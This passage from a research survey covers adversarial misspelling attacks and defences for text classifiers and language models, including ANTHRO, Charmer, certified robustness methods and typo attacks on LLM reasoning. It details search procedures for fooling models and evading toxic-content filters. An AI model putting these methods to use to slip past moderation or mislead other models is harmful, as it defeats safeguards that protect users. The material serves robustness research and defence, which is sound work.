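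Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, extended the idea from shape to other changes that readers are thought to tolerate. Their benchmark, Zéroe, alters text in ten ways. Nine are scrambled inner letters, missing vowels (*hrmlss*), missing last letters, words run together, stray symbols (*h}ar}m}less*), keyboard slips, recorded human errors, spellings by ear (*attaks*) and lookalike characters. They included the tenth, fully scrambled words, for completeness, without assuming that people can read them. They based their choices mostly on earlier research on reading, and acknowledge that the results are "not always natural".

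Zéroe tested all its attacks on RoBERTa, altering up to 80% of the words. Lookalike characters and stray symbols lowered scores the most. Phonetic misspellings lowered them the least, by at most 10 points, which seems to contradict ANTHRO's success with similar misspellings. Most of the difference comes from the methods. Zéroe generated one phonetic misspelling per word with a neural network, and many were identical to the original or failed a pronunciation check, so few words changed. It also chose words at random, whereas ANTHRO can try many recorded spellings of the most important word and keep the most damaging one.

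The three projects therefore rest on different assumptions about readers. VIPER requires them to recognise shapes, and Zéroe requires them to decode a text by any means available. ANTHRO relies on their having seen the spelling before, and only this assumption bears directly on plausibility.

### Which version looks human

Le and colleagues tested that assumption. They attacked BERT with 200 toxic comments, kept those on which both ANTHRO and TextBugger had succeeded, and showed people the two altered versions beside the original. In one task, people chose which version better preserved the meaning, and in a separate task, which was more likely to have been written by a person. They could also answer that they couldn't decide. In one pair, *CHEATER* was misspelled as *CHETAER* in one version and *CHETER* in the other.

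The judges were Mechanical Turk workers and professional annotators experienced with toxic text. A score of 50% would mean no preference between the attack and TextBugger.

| Comparison with TextBugger | Mechanical Turk | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO, meaning | 82% | 75% |
| ANTHRO, human writing | 71% | 70% |
| ANTHRO-β, meaning | 64% | 68% |
| ANTHRO-β, human writing | 70% | 73% |

All eight results are statistically significant, though each is based on only about 40 to 50 scores. The two groups agree closely on human writing, which makes a chance result less likely.

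The annotators had different ideas of what makes a misspelling natural. Some preferred spellings that looked like genuine typos or were easier to understand, such as *faiilure* over *faioure*. Others relied on what they had seen on Reddit or in YouTube comments, or searched Reddit to see how common a spelling was, and so preferred *kiills* to *klils*. For the same reason, they preferred *ign0rant* to *ignorajt*, although the zero is obviously deliberate. Annotators also considered which word had changed, and found *ewited* for *edited* odd, perhaps because nobody has a reason to disguise that word.

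The comparison has a narrow scope. Judges saw only machine-altered texts, so they could prefer ANTHRO's version and still find it strange. Including only texts on which both attacks succeeded makes the pairs comparable, but it leaves out comments on which only one succeeded, and those may have needed heavier changes. The texts were also toxic comments, where readers expect disguised words, so readers might judge *gaarbage* quite differently in a letter from a bank.

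*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* gives a better idea of what readers suspect, because its survey included unaltered texts. In it, 378 people judged over 3,000 short reviews, some of them altered by one of nine attacks that replace whole words. They took 60.3% of the altered texts for a computer's work, but also 21.4% of the originals. The 21.4% is the baseline, since no attack can be expected to arouse less suspicion than ordinary writing. People gave the right label to 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of the altered texts, so the attacks had often damaged the meaning too.

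None of this measures misspellings directly. The survey left out character-level attacks as "easily detectable by humans" and did not test that claim. Its one result on errors is hard to interpret. The survey concludes that grammatical errors don't make a text more suspicious. But when asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, people judged 73% of the altered texts with the answer "no" to be a computer's work, against 44.6% of those with the answer "yes". Read literally, these figures link errors with more suspicion.

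Readers' suspicions may also be changing. In 2026 some writers began adding typos to show that no AI had written their text, and *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes a communication researcher who thinks a typo can now suggest care. Others are unconvinced. A reader in To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI* finds that a mistake stands out in an otherwise perfect paragraph, and *Contrariwise* (Hollandbeck, 2026) points out that scammers have long planted small errors to seem authentic.

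### Classifying by sound, and training on collected spellings

Le and colleagues tried two defences. The first is a small neural network that receives the Soundex++ code of each word instead of its letters, so *dirty* and *dirrrty* are the same input, much as they would be under Jones and colleagues' shared codes. The second trains BERT further on altered spellings. The attacker's list is unavailable to the defender, who collects spellings from a separate set of 34 million news comments instead. These are the attack success rates on two of the three collections.

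| Classifier | ANTHRO, toxic comments | ANTHRO, cyberbullying | ANTHRO-β, toxic comments | ANTHRO-β, cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| BERT trained on collected spellings | 41% | 35% | 72% | 67% |
| Sound model | 14% | 15% | 86% | 92% |

The sound model works against ANTHRO, as it almost has to, because ANTHRO chooses spellings that keep a word's sound code. TextBugger can also use spellings that change the code, such as *gabrage* for *garbage*, and when the attacker may use these, the sound model does slightly worse than an undefended BERT. The sound model also gives *dirty* and *dirt* the same code, so it must lose some information even without an attack.

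Training on collected spellings defends better against the combined attack, but about 70% of those attacks still succeed. It roughly halves the success rate of ANTHRO alone, even though the defender's spellings come from different comments, so people evidently reuse many of the same alterations. This BERT model also stayed fairly steady under random alterations at the levels where Perspective declined.

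*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Yiran and colleagues, 2023) turned the index into a public tool. It held over 2 million distinct strings under more than 400,000 sound codes and kept adding new strings from Reddit and Twitter. Users could look up the variants of a word, insert them into a text at random to test a model, or track how often people used them. By default, it returned variants within an edit distance of 3, which allowed spellings such as *dirrrty*.

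CrypText could also use the index in reverse to clean a text. For an odd string, it finds the English words with the same sound code and a similar spelling, then uses a language model such as BERT to pick the one that best fits the sentence. The context can decide between words that share a code, such as *dirt* and *dirty*.

However, correcting every word before classifying the text discards some information about the writer's attitude, because people don't alter words at random. In a search of tweets from November 2021, 46% of those containing *vaccine* were negative. When the search also covered altered spellings, the share rose to 61%. The CrypText team suggests using altered words as a clue, as Davy did for spam.

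## Searching all single-character edits (Charmer, 2024)

ANTHRO limits the attacker to spellings that people have written. Charmer, a black-box attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, drops nearly all such limits. It can put any character anywhere in a text, and it tries to make the model answer wrongly with as few edits as possible. It is therefore a good test of a model's fragility, though its edits don't resemble ordinary typos closely.

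### Robustness within k edits

A classifier f is k-robust at a text S if f(S′) = f(S) for every text S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ k, where d is the edit distance. Robustness is defined per text, so a classifier may be 2-robust at a long review but not 1-robust at a short one. Swapping two adjacent characters counts as two edits, so 1-robustness doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same when *doctor* becomes *doctro*.

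The definition doesn't require that a person would still read the text correctly. If changing *now* to *not* changes the label, the classifier isn't 1-robust at that text, even though the new label may be right. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call every such S′ an adversarial example.

### Three edits as one operation

To search all the texts at distance 1, a program has to handle insertions, deletions and replacements. Charmer turns them into a single operation by placing a blank between all the characters and at both ends. *Hello* becomes

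·H·e·l·l·o·

which has 11 positions. (The blank isn't a space. It disappears when the program puts the text back together.) Every edit now consists of choosing a position and writing a new character there.

| Position | New character | Expanded text | Result | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | ·H·a·l·l·o· | Hallo | Replacement |
| 6 | blank | ·H·e···l·o· | Helo | Deletion |
| 11 | o | ·H·e·l·l·oo | Helloo | Insertion |

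Different choices can produce the same string, since deleting the *l* at position 8 also gives *Helo*. With 26 letters, ignoring case, *Hello* has 11 × 27 = 297 choices, which produce 281 different strings, including *Hello* itself.

A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions, and an alphabet of A characters gives A + 1 choices at each. An insertion makes the text one character longer, so the next edit may have 2L + 3 positions. The number of ways to make k edits is therefore at most

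(A + 1)ᵏ · (2L + 1)(2L + 3) … (2L + 2k − 1).

| Edits | *Hello*, 26 letters | News text, 200 characters, alphabet of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 297 | 33,283 |
| 2 | 104,247 | 1.1 billion |
| 3 | 42 million | 37 trillion |

These are upper limits because they include duplicates, but the number of distinct texts still grows exponentially with k. Appending up to k characters to a text already gives 1 + A + A² + … + Aᵏ different texts.

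### The search

Charmer makes one edit at a time and runs the classifier on only some of the possible edits.

1. It replaces each position of the expanded text in turn with a trial character, a space, and runs the classifier on every version. Where the text already has a space, it removes the space instead.
2. It keeps the n positions where this did the most harm, usually 20.
3. It tries every character of the alphabet, and the blank, at each of those positions.
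4. It applies the most harmful edit. If the label changes, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1 with the edited text, until it reaches the limit of 10 edits, or 20 for news texts.

For the 200-character news text, each edit takes 401 runs to choose the positions and 20 × 83 = 1,660 runs to choose the character. The total of 2,061 is about a sixteenth of the 33,283 runs that a full search would need.

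Charmer measures harm with the loss

L = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class),

so the attack has succeeded once L reaches 0. Suppose a classifier scores a business story 3.1 for Business, 2.6 for Science/Technology and 2.0 for World, which gives L = −0.5. One edit lowers Business to 2.7 but also lowers Science/Technology to 1.9, so World becomes the closest rival and L falls to −0.7. Another edit lowers Business only to 3.0 but raises Science/Technology to 2.9, so L rises to −0.1. Charmer prefers the edit that raises Science/Technology, because it brings the text closer to a wrong label.

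DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words once and keep that order, while Charmer rescores every position after each edit. The old scores may no longer hold, because an edit can change how the tokenizer splits a word or move the model closer to predicting a different wrong class. Rescoring also helps with redundant words such as *definitely* and *favorite*, because the second matters more once the first is gone.

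Choosing positions with a trial character rarely makes the attack miss good edits. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with an exhaustive search over single edits in twelve settings of a small character-level classifier. Accuracy under Charmer was at most 0.2 percentage points above the true worst case. They couldn't run the exhaustive search for two edits, where choosing one edit at a time is more likely to miss the best combination.

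### Results on BERT

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained on AG News. The similarity column compares the original and altered texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the network that TextBugger uses.

| Attack | Success | Average edit distance | Similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 8.7 |
| Charmer, one position (n = 1) | 95.9% | 4.9 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
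| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | 90.0% | 6.3 | 0.86 | 49.5 |
| TextFooler (whole words) | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 0.90 | 1.5 |

The distances cover only successful attacks, which flatters the attacks that fail on harder texts. Charmer therefore leads by more than the column suggests.

Charmer probably outperforms Pruthi and colleagues' attack because their rules forbid many of the edits Charmer can make. Rescoring can't explain the lead, since both attacks search again after each edit. Rescoring probably does help Charmer against DeepWordBug, but Charmer also tries every character in the alphabet, and the results don't separate the two effects.

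Shorter texts needed even fewer edits. On sentences from film reviews, Charmer succeeded every time with an average of 1.5 edits, and a single edit was enough for 64% of them. On AG News, 3.7 edits would misspell about 9% of the words in an average text if each edit fell in a different word. DeepWordBug's original budget of 30 edits allowed a far higher share, but 9% is still more than Kukich's figure for typed conversation.

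The altered texts usually failed to fool models other than the one they were prepared against. On AG News, at most 9.8% succeeded. The highest rate on any task was 55.5%, for texts prepared against BERT and tested on RoBERTa.

### Why DeepWordBug overtook TextBugger

TextBugger beat DeepWordBug on every system in its own paper, but it is ten points behind in the AG News results above. One reason may be that DeepWordBug has improved. If Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the TextAttack version, as their use of that library's models suggests, DeepWordBug compared several edits of each word instead of making one at random, and had a far larger budget than the 10% of words it could alter in the original comparison.

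TextBugger's similarity threshold also puts it at a disadvantage. DeepWordBug has no such check, and its successful texts had an average similarity of only 0.78, so TextBugger's original threshold of 0.8 would have ruled out many of them.

A third possibility is that TextBugger's lookalike characters work better against older models. These characters produced at least one unknown-word placeholder in 48% of TextBugger's altered news texts, while DeepWordBug's edits produced none. A placeholder only hides a word from BERT, whereas ordinary wrong letters can break the word into misleading pieces.

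The order also depends on the model and the task. On ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, TextBugger again led on AG News, by 71.8% to 56.9%. Across all three models tested, DeepWordBug led on film reviews and TextBugger led on the three tasks that compare two sentences.

TextBugger's large edit distance is easier to explain. It can replace whole words, and changing *journey* to *voyage* counts as five edits.

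### Language models as classifiers

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna. They put each review into a prompt that asked whether it was positive or negative and ended with "The answer is". They took the answer with the higher next-word probability as the model's label. Because these models are slow to run, Charmer first masked each token to find the ten most important ones. It then tested 40 positions within those tokens and tried new characters only at the most damaging one.

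| Task | Model | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Charmer | Charmer's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 2 | 50.8% | 41.9% | 95.5% | 2.6 |
| Film reviews | Vicuna | 30.7% | 23.0% | 91.9% | 2.5 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | Llama 2 | 49.9% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 2.4 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | Vicuna | 43.8% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 2.0 |
| Does one text imply the other? | Llama 2 | 51.0% | 79.6% | 97.1% | 1.7 |
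| Does one text imply the other? | Vicuna | | 71.8% | 89.1% | 1.6 |

(The empty cell is deliberate. The paper prints the same four numbers there as for Llama 2, including the running time, so one set is probably a copying error.)

These models were much larger than BERT, but their size gave them little protection against an attacker who could compare probabilities after every edit. Both models date from 2023, and the test required them to answer immediately, without reasoning. In Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests, misspellings still lowered the accuracy of the newer Llama-3.1-8B, even though no attacker had chosen the words.

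### Relaxing one rule at a time

Charmer's most striking results concern two defences. The word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues guesses the intended words, and the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues assign similar spellings the same code. Both teams had tested their defences against attackers who follow strict rules. Using film reviews and BERT, Abad Rocamora and colleagues imposed five such rules on Charmer, then removed them one at a time.

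| Rules the attacker follows | Success against the recogniser | Success against the codes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| All except "only lowercase English letters" | 99.2% | 98.09% |
| All except "leave the first character alone" | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| All except "leave the last character alone" | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| All except "edit each word only once" | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| All except "leave words of under four characters alone" | 74.6% | 0.96% |
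| None | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 0.96% to 98.09% comes from letting the attacker use characters other than the 26 lowercase letters. For film reviews, these include spaces, digits, punctuation marks and a few accented letters. The same change raised success against the codes from 2.9% to 96.6% on one sentence-pair task and from 1.1% to 94.6% on another.

Spaces do so much damage because both defences treat anything between two spaces as a word. When Charmer changed *charming* to *ch rming*, the recogniser turned it into *cold running*. When it changed *astounding* to *asto nding*, the codes turned it into *also nothing*.

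Some of the newly permitted edits, such as misplaced spaces, look like human errors, and an attack that excludes them all is unrealistically weak. But the rule also excluded edits such as *%harming*, which hardly anyone would type by accident. The 98.09% figure combines both kinds of edit, so it doesn't measure how well the codes would withstand natural-looking errors.

The results for first and last letters are better evidence on this point. In those tests, Charmer still used only lowercase letters and edited each word at most once, but it beat the codes 89% and 72% of the time. People do misspell first and last letters, but Charmer could also choose letters from anywhere on the keyboard and misspell several words in one sentence.

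Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences give a false sense of robustness and that adversarial training is more promising. But training with Charmer is slow. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a faster search that tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there. Attacking a batch of 128 texts took 3 seconds instead of 118, and the trained model was almost as robust as one trained with Charmer.

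Applied to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the method raised the text encoder's accuracy on AG News under one edit from 44.5% to 63.3%. It worked best with a ban on edits that create a new English word. Without the ban, the strongest training lowered accuracy on images from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because a model trained to treat *goat* and *coat* as the same caption learns to ignore real differences.

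### Small edits that readers would notice

Charmer most often inserts punctuation and symbols, such as brackets, question marks, dollar signs and percentage signs. Its published examples include *for$ce*, *p4art*, *biggeAt* and *no$an* (for the director Nolan). Readers can still work out most of these words, but few would think the writer had spelled them that way.

A few examples don't preserve the meaning either. One turns "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" into "Everyone really Yikes the newest benefits". Another changes *not* to *Got* in a sentence saying that articles are not able to be searched, which removes the negation. Both have an edit distance of 1 and count as successful attacks, although the second edit may have made the new label correct.

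Edit distance shows how little an attacker had to change, so it is a good measure of the model's weakness. But it is a poor substitute for a reader's judgement, since *%harming* and *harming* are both one edit from *charming*, while *chraming*, which simply swaps two adjacent letters, is two edits away.

The sentence encoder has different faults. On AG News, the attack with the highest average similarity, 0.97, was BAE-R, which replaces whole words and changed the company name "Turner Newall" to "Turner controls". DeepWordBug's misspellings averaged 0.78, though a reader could correct most of them. The encoder is also a neural network, so misspellings may disturb it as they do the classifier.

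Abad Rocamora and colleagues warn against a third measure, perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. Under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. Reversing the opinion therefore raises perplexity far less than doubling a letter. None of the three measures can replace asking people what they understood and whether they found the spelling odd.

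### Proving that no edit works

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's true robustness. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because certification proves that no edit within a given distance can change the model's answer.

In their 2025 paper on certified robustness, Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtain the proof from a limit on how much one edit can change the scores. Let g(S) be the margin, the score of the correct class minus that of a rival. If a number G satisfies

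|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · d(S, S′)

for all pairs of texts, then each edit can lower the margin by at most G. This G is called a Lipschitz constant. The certified radius, the number of edits for which the answer is safe, is g(S)/G rounded down, taking the smallest result over all rival classes.

Their method, LipsLev, finds G by multiplying limits for each layer of a network that reads single characters. The limit for the embeddings is the most that inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change them. The limit for the filters sums the effects on every window of text that contains the character. Edit distance applies only to strings, so between layers LipsLev uses a related distance for sequences of number lists, in which replacing one list with another adds the difference between the two.

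Suppose the limits are 1.5 for the embeddings, 4 for the filters and 0.5 for the final scores. Then G = 1.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 3. A text with a margin of 7 has a certified radius of 2, because two edits leave a margin of at least 1. Three edits could bring it as low as −2.

In an ordinary network, G is far too large for this to work. On film reviews it was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how distance was measured, and the method could certify nothing. The researchers therefore divided each layer's output by its limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This made the classifier much less accurate, and one version fell from 87% to 67% on clean text.

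The table gives the most favourable version for each collection.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | Under Charmer, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Under Charmer, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

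On fake news, the certified figures almost reach the accuracy under attack, so little uncertainty remains, although that row covers only 50 texts. On a larger sample of 1,000, LipsLev certified 88.9% of texts for one edit, 38.5% for four and 4.3% for ten. On the other three collections, the wide gap may mean that the proof is too conservative, that Charmer misses some successful edits, or both. For one edit, the proof is too conservative, because exhaustive search agrees with Charmer almost exactly.

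A news text had at most 722 variants with one neighbouring-key replacement, the kind of edit that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' 2019 guarantee covered. That maximum rises to 85,686 when the attacker can insert, delete or replace any single character. LipsLev covers all of these in about a hundredth of a second, while checking them one by one took 29 seconds per text.

### Certificates for larger models

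LipsLev works only for simple convolutional networks. It does not provide a limit for tokenizers, where one changed letter can alter several tokens. Transformers, the type of network used in BERT and current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form. A 2026 tutorial, *Lipschitz Thinking*, still describes the method as a first step for language.

Another approach treats the model as a black box and relies on voting. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes random tokens from each, classifies the shortened copies and returns the most common answer. The proof works because an attacker's edit can't affect a copy from which it has been deleted.

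If the system deletes each token with probability 0.9, one replaced token survives in 10% of the copies. At least one of r replaced tokens survives in 1 − 0.9ʳ of the copies, and only those copies' votes can change. Suppose the correct class wins by 80% to 20%. Three replacements affect 27.1% of the copies, so in the worst case the correct class still wins by 52.9% to 47.1%. Four affect 34.4%, which could reverse the result, so the certified radius is 3. The system can only estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

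Earlier versions deleted the same share of tokens from every text. AdaptDel deletes a larger share from longer texts, because they can lose more words and remain recognisable. With RoBERTa on four collections of reviews, emails and news, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. The paper also reports that the typical number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about four or five more edits, because a single edit to a text of a few hundred tokens has tens of millions of possible outcomes.

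Those edits are changes to tokens, not letters. When a misspelling turns *doctor* into *doc* and *tro*, it counts as two token edits. Tao and colleagues tested five tokenizers and found that, at the same noise level of 10%, character errors changed the token sequence by 66% to 86% of its length, compared with 9% to 11% for edits to whole words. A radius that seems large in tokens may therefore cover only a few typos.

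It isn't clear whether LipsLev or voting is better for single-character edits. Huang and colleagues say LipsLev's accuracy and guarantees are much weaker than those from voting. But when Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied an earlier voting method to their own character-level classifiers, it certified only 4.6% of news texts for one edit, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev. Voting did better on film-review sentences, certifying 22.4% against 18.7% for LipsLev's best version. Abad Rocamora and colleagues appear to have used classifiers that weren't trained on texts with 90% of the letters missing, which would put voting at a disadvantage.

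Certification also relies on edit distance, which Huang and colleagues call a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning, and a small edit can still change the meaning. A classifier can usually ignore a change from *now* to *not* when identifying the topic of a news story, but it should not ignore that change when judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives robustness certificates that combine Lipschitz constants with the statistical effects of noise inside the model. The certificates cover random disturbances that follow a stated pattern, which are closer to accidental typos than to edits an attacker selects to do the most damage.

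## Typing errors in prompts to large language models (2024 to 2026)

Charmer could attack Llama 2 and Vicuna because Abad Rocamora and colleagues used them as classifiers and compared the probabilities of a few fixed answers. Most people instead type a question and receive a written answer, often with several steps of reasoning. Someone who misspells a word in a prompt usually wants a correct answer, so accidental errors matter at least as much here as attacks do.

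### When the output is a written answer

DeepWordBug and TextBugger need confidence scores, but a chatbot may return only text. An attacker can then see that an answer is still right but not whether the last edit brought the model closer to a mistake. An attacker with access to the model's internals can instead choose a sentence in advance and measure the probability the model assigns to it. Many systems also pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a different answer after a typing error does not prove that the error caused it.

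Typing errors can occur in a prompt's instruction (such as "Let's think step by step") or in the problem itself. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* that DeepWordBug's misspellings of the instruction lowered the accuracy of three models by only about 0.1 percentage points. Four deliberately chosen errors in the problem lowered the same models' accuracy by 8 to 12 points. A model can infer a standard instruction from a few intact words, but the facts of a problem often appear only once.

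The model may also correct a misspelling without mentioning it. A right answer doesn't prove that the model corrected the word, since it may not have needed that word to answer.

Large language models, like translation systems, need separate tests for random typing errors and deliberately chosen ones. Gan and colleagues' results show that a model can perform almost as well with random errors as without them and still do badly against chosen ones.

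### Chosen errors in reasoning problems

Gan and colleagues' Adversarial Typo Attack is a white-box attack. It alters a question Q so that the model becomes more likely to produce one fixed sentence T, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." For an altered question Q′, the attack minimises

L(Q′) = −log p(T | Q′),

where p(T | Q′) is the probability that the model answers Q′ with T. It works in rounds:

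1. It calculates the gradient of L and keeps the k words with the most influence.
2. It makes a batch of altered copies of the question. For each copy, it picks one of those words at random, then a random letter in the word, and applies a random typing error.
3. It runs the model on every copy and keeps the one with the lowest L.
4. It starts again from that copy until it has made the permitted number of edits.

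The attack uses the gradient only to choose which words to alter, as TextBugger's white-box version does, so it works on models that take in subwords. The permitted errors are pressing a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, omitting a letter and adding a space.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives T a probability of one in a million for the original question, two in a million after one misspelling and three in a million after another. L falls from 13.8 to 13.1 or 12.7, so the attack keeps the second misspelling. The model is still almost certain not to refuse. The method assumes that edits which make a refusal slightly more likely also disturb the reasoning. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, misspelling *year* as *yar* and *has* as *haas* led a model to reverse the relationship between the numbers of novels somebody wrote this year and last year.

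The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. Gan and colleagues attacked the first three models directly and tested the other four on the questions they had altered to mislead Mistral-7B.

| Model | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
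| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% |

Eight edits turned more than half of Mistral-7B's correct answers into wrong ones. The losses were smaller on two broader benchmarks. On one of them, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 42.7%.

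Random errors of the same kinds had much less effect. With four in each GSM8K question, Mistral-7B scored 39.2%, Vicuna-33B scored 37.4%, and Gemma-7B scored 40.3%, slightly above its score without errors. The attack results are therefore a poor guide to the effect of four accidental typos.

Gan and colleagues conclude from GPT-4's small losses in accuracy that typos hardly affect a model with human-level comprehension. But they chose the typos to mislead Mistral-7B, and a search against GPT-4 itself might have found more damaging ones. The losses also weren't negligible, since eight edits raised GPT-4's error rate from 12% to 19% on a sample of 100 mathematics problems.

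They also call the edits imperceptible, but they did not ask any readers. Their evidence is that the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined, stayed above 0.8. This is a weak test, because a text of 50 different words with five of them misspelled would still score 45/55, or 0.82, if each word counts as one token. How visible the edits are depends mostly on their kind. In a 37-word question about beef jerky, eight edits produced only two visible misspellings, *beec* and *jer kg*. The others were presumably extra spaces between words, which few people would notice and which were the attack's most common edit. But in an 11-word question, eight edits produced *follwing*, *sntence*, *szfe* and *firsst*, which anybody would see.

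All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024. Later ones solve nearly all such problems on clean text, but typing errors can still lower their accuracy. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, answered 95% of a GSM8K sample correctly, but 79% after random letter swaps in 10% of the words.

### Modelling how people type in twelve languages

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) objects that the edits in most robustness tests are "largely theoretical", because researchers choose them to probe a model rather than to reproduce what users do. Zhao and colleagues had addressed this in 2025 with MulTypo, the program behind the imitated typing errors in their translation test. It makes random errors but weights them by typing habits:

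- **Words:** The chance of an error grows with the square root of a word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get one as a four-letter word. After each error, the word's weight halves.
- **Positions:** Errors are more likely in the middle or at the end of a word than at the beginning.
- **Replacements:** The wrong letter comes from a neighbouring key on the keyboard for that language.
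- **Swaps:** Two letters change places only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. The rule allows *teh* for *the* but no swap in *were*, which the left hand types alone.

The program can also delete or insert a letter. It does not change numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as *three*, because a wrong number would change the problem.

To test whether the errors look natural, Zhao and colleagues showed 30 sentences to at least 15 people per language. MulTypo had altered half of the sentences, and a simpler program that ignores the keyboard had altered the rest. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for the simpler program. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages and slightly worse in Arabic. Most of the attacks in earlier sections lack such direct evidence on plausibility.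 However, the judges saw no sentences with real typing errors, so the test has no baseline. Some of the sentences also had errors in 70% of their words, which is an unrealistic rate for human typing.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. They added errors to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in each problem but left the instructions intact. Scores fell least when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Qwen's scores on it hardly changed at the 10% rate. Mathematics scores fell much more, dropping from about 48% to 33% at the 40% rate for the Gemma models trained to follow instructions. Training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text but gave no extra protection against typos, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

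Larger models were often but not always more robust. With 10% of the words misspelt, the average score fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. For Qwen, it fell by 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy on clean text predicts robustness even less reliably than size does. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting users' requests. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but random typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as they lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. Typing everything in lower case or leaving out punctuation made almost no difference.

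The losses also varied by language. These are the relative losses in Zhao and colleagues' tests with errors in 10% of the words.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% gain | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | 0.2% gain | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
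| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Qwen's performance fell more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic, although Zhao and colleagues write that English is consistently the most robust language. All three model families did badly in Hindi, which fits the paper's explanation that models cope better in languages with plenty of training text and a familiar script. The languages didn't all have the same tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

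When many words were altered, realistic errors did less harm than crude ones. With 70% of the words altered, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters solved 38.8% of the mathematics problems containing MulTypo's errors but 12.0% of those altered by the simpler program. One possible reason, besides the models' familiarity with real typos, is that MulTypo doesn't alter numbers. If the simpler program did, some of its problems no longer had their original answers.

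### Typing by sound in Japanese

MulTypo works as if each key produced one character of the text. But most people type Japanese by entering the sounds of a word in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. Typing *sanka*, for example, gives 参加, "participation". One slip on the keyboard can therefore replace the whole word.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) imitated five kinds of error and tested eleven models, with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, on 384 multiple-choice questions. Each altered question had errors in about 10% of the characters or words that the given kind of error could affect.

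| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | *sanka* becomes 参加 (participation) | 60.9% |
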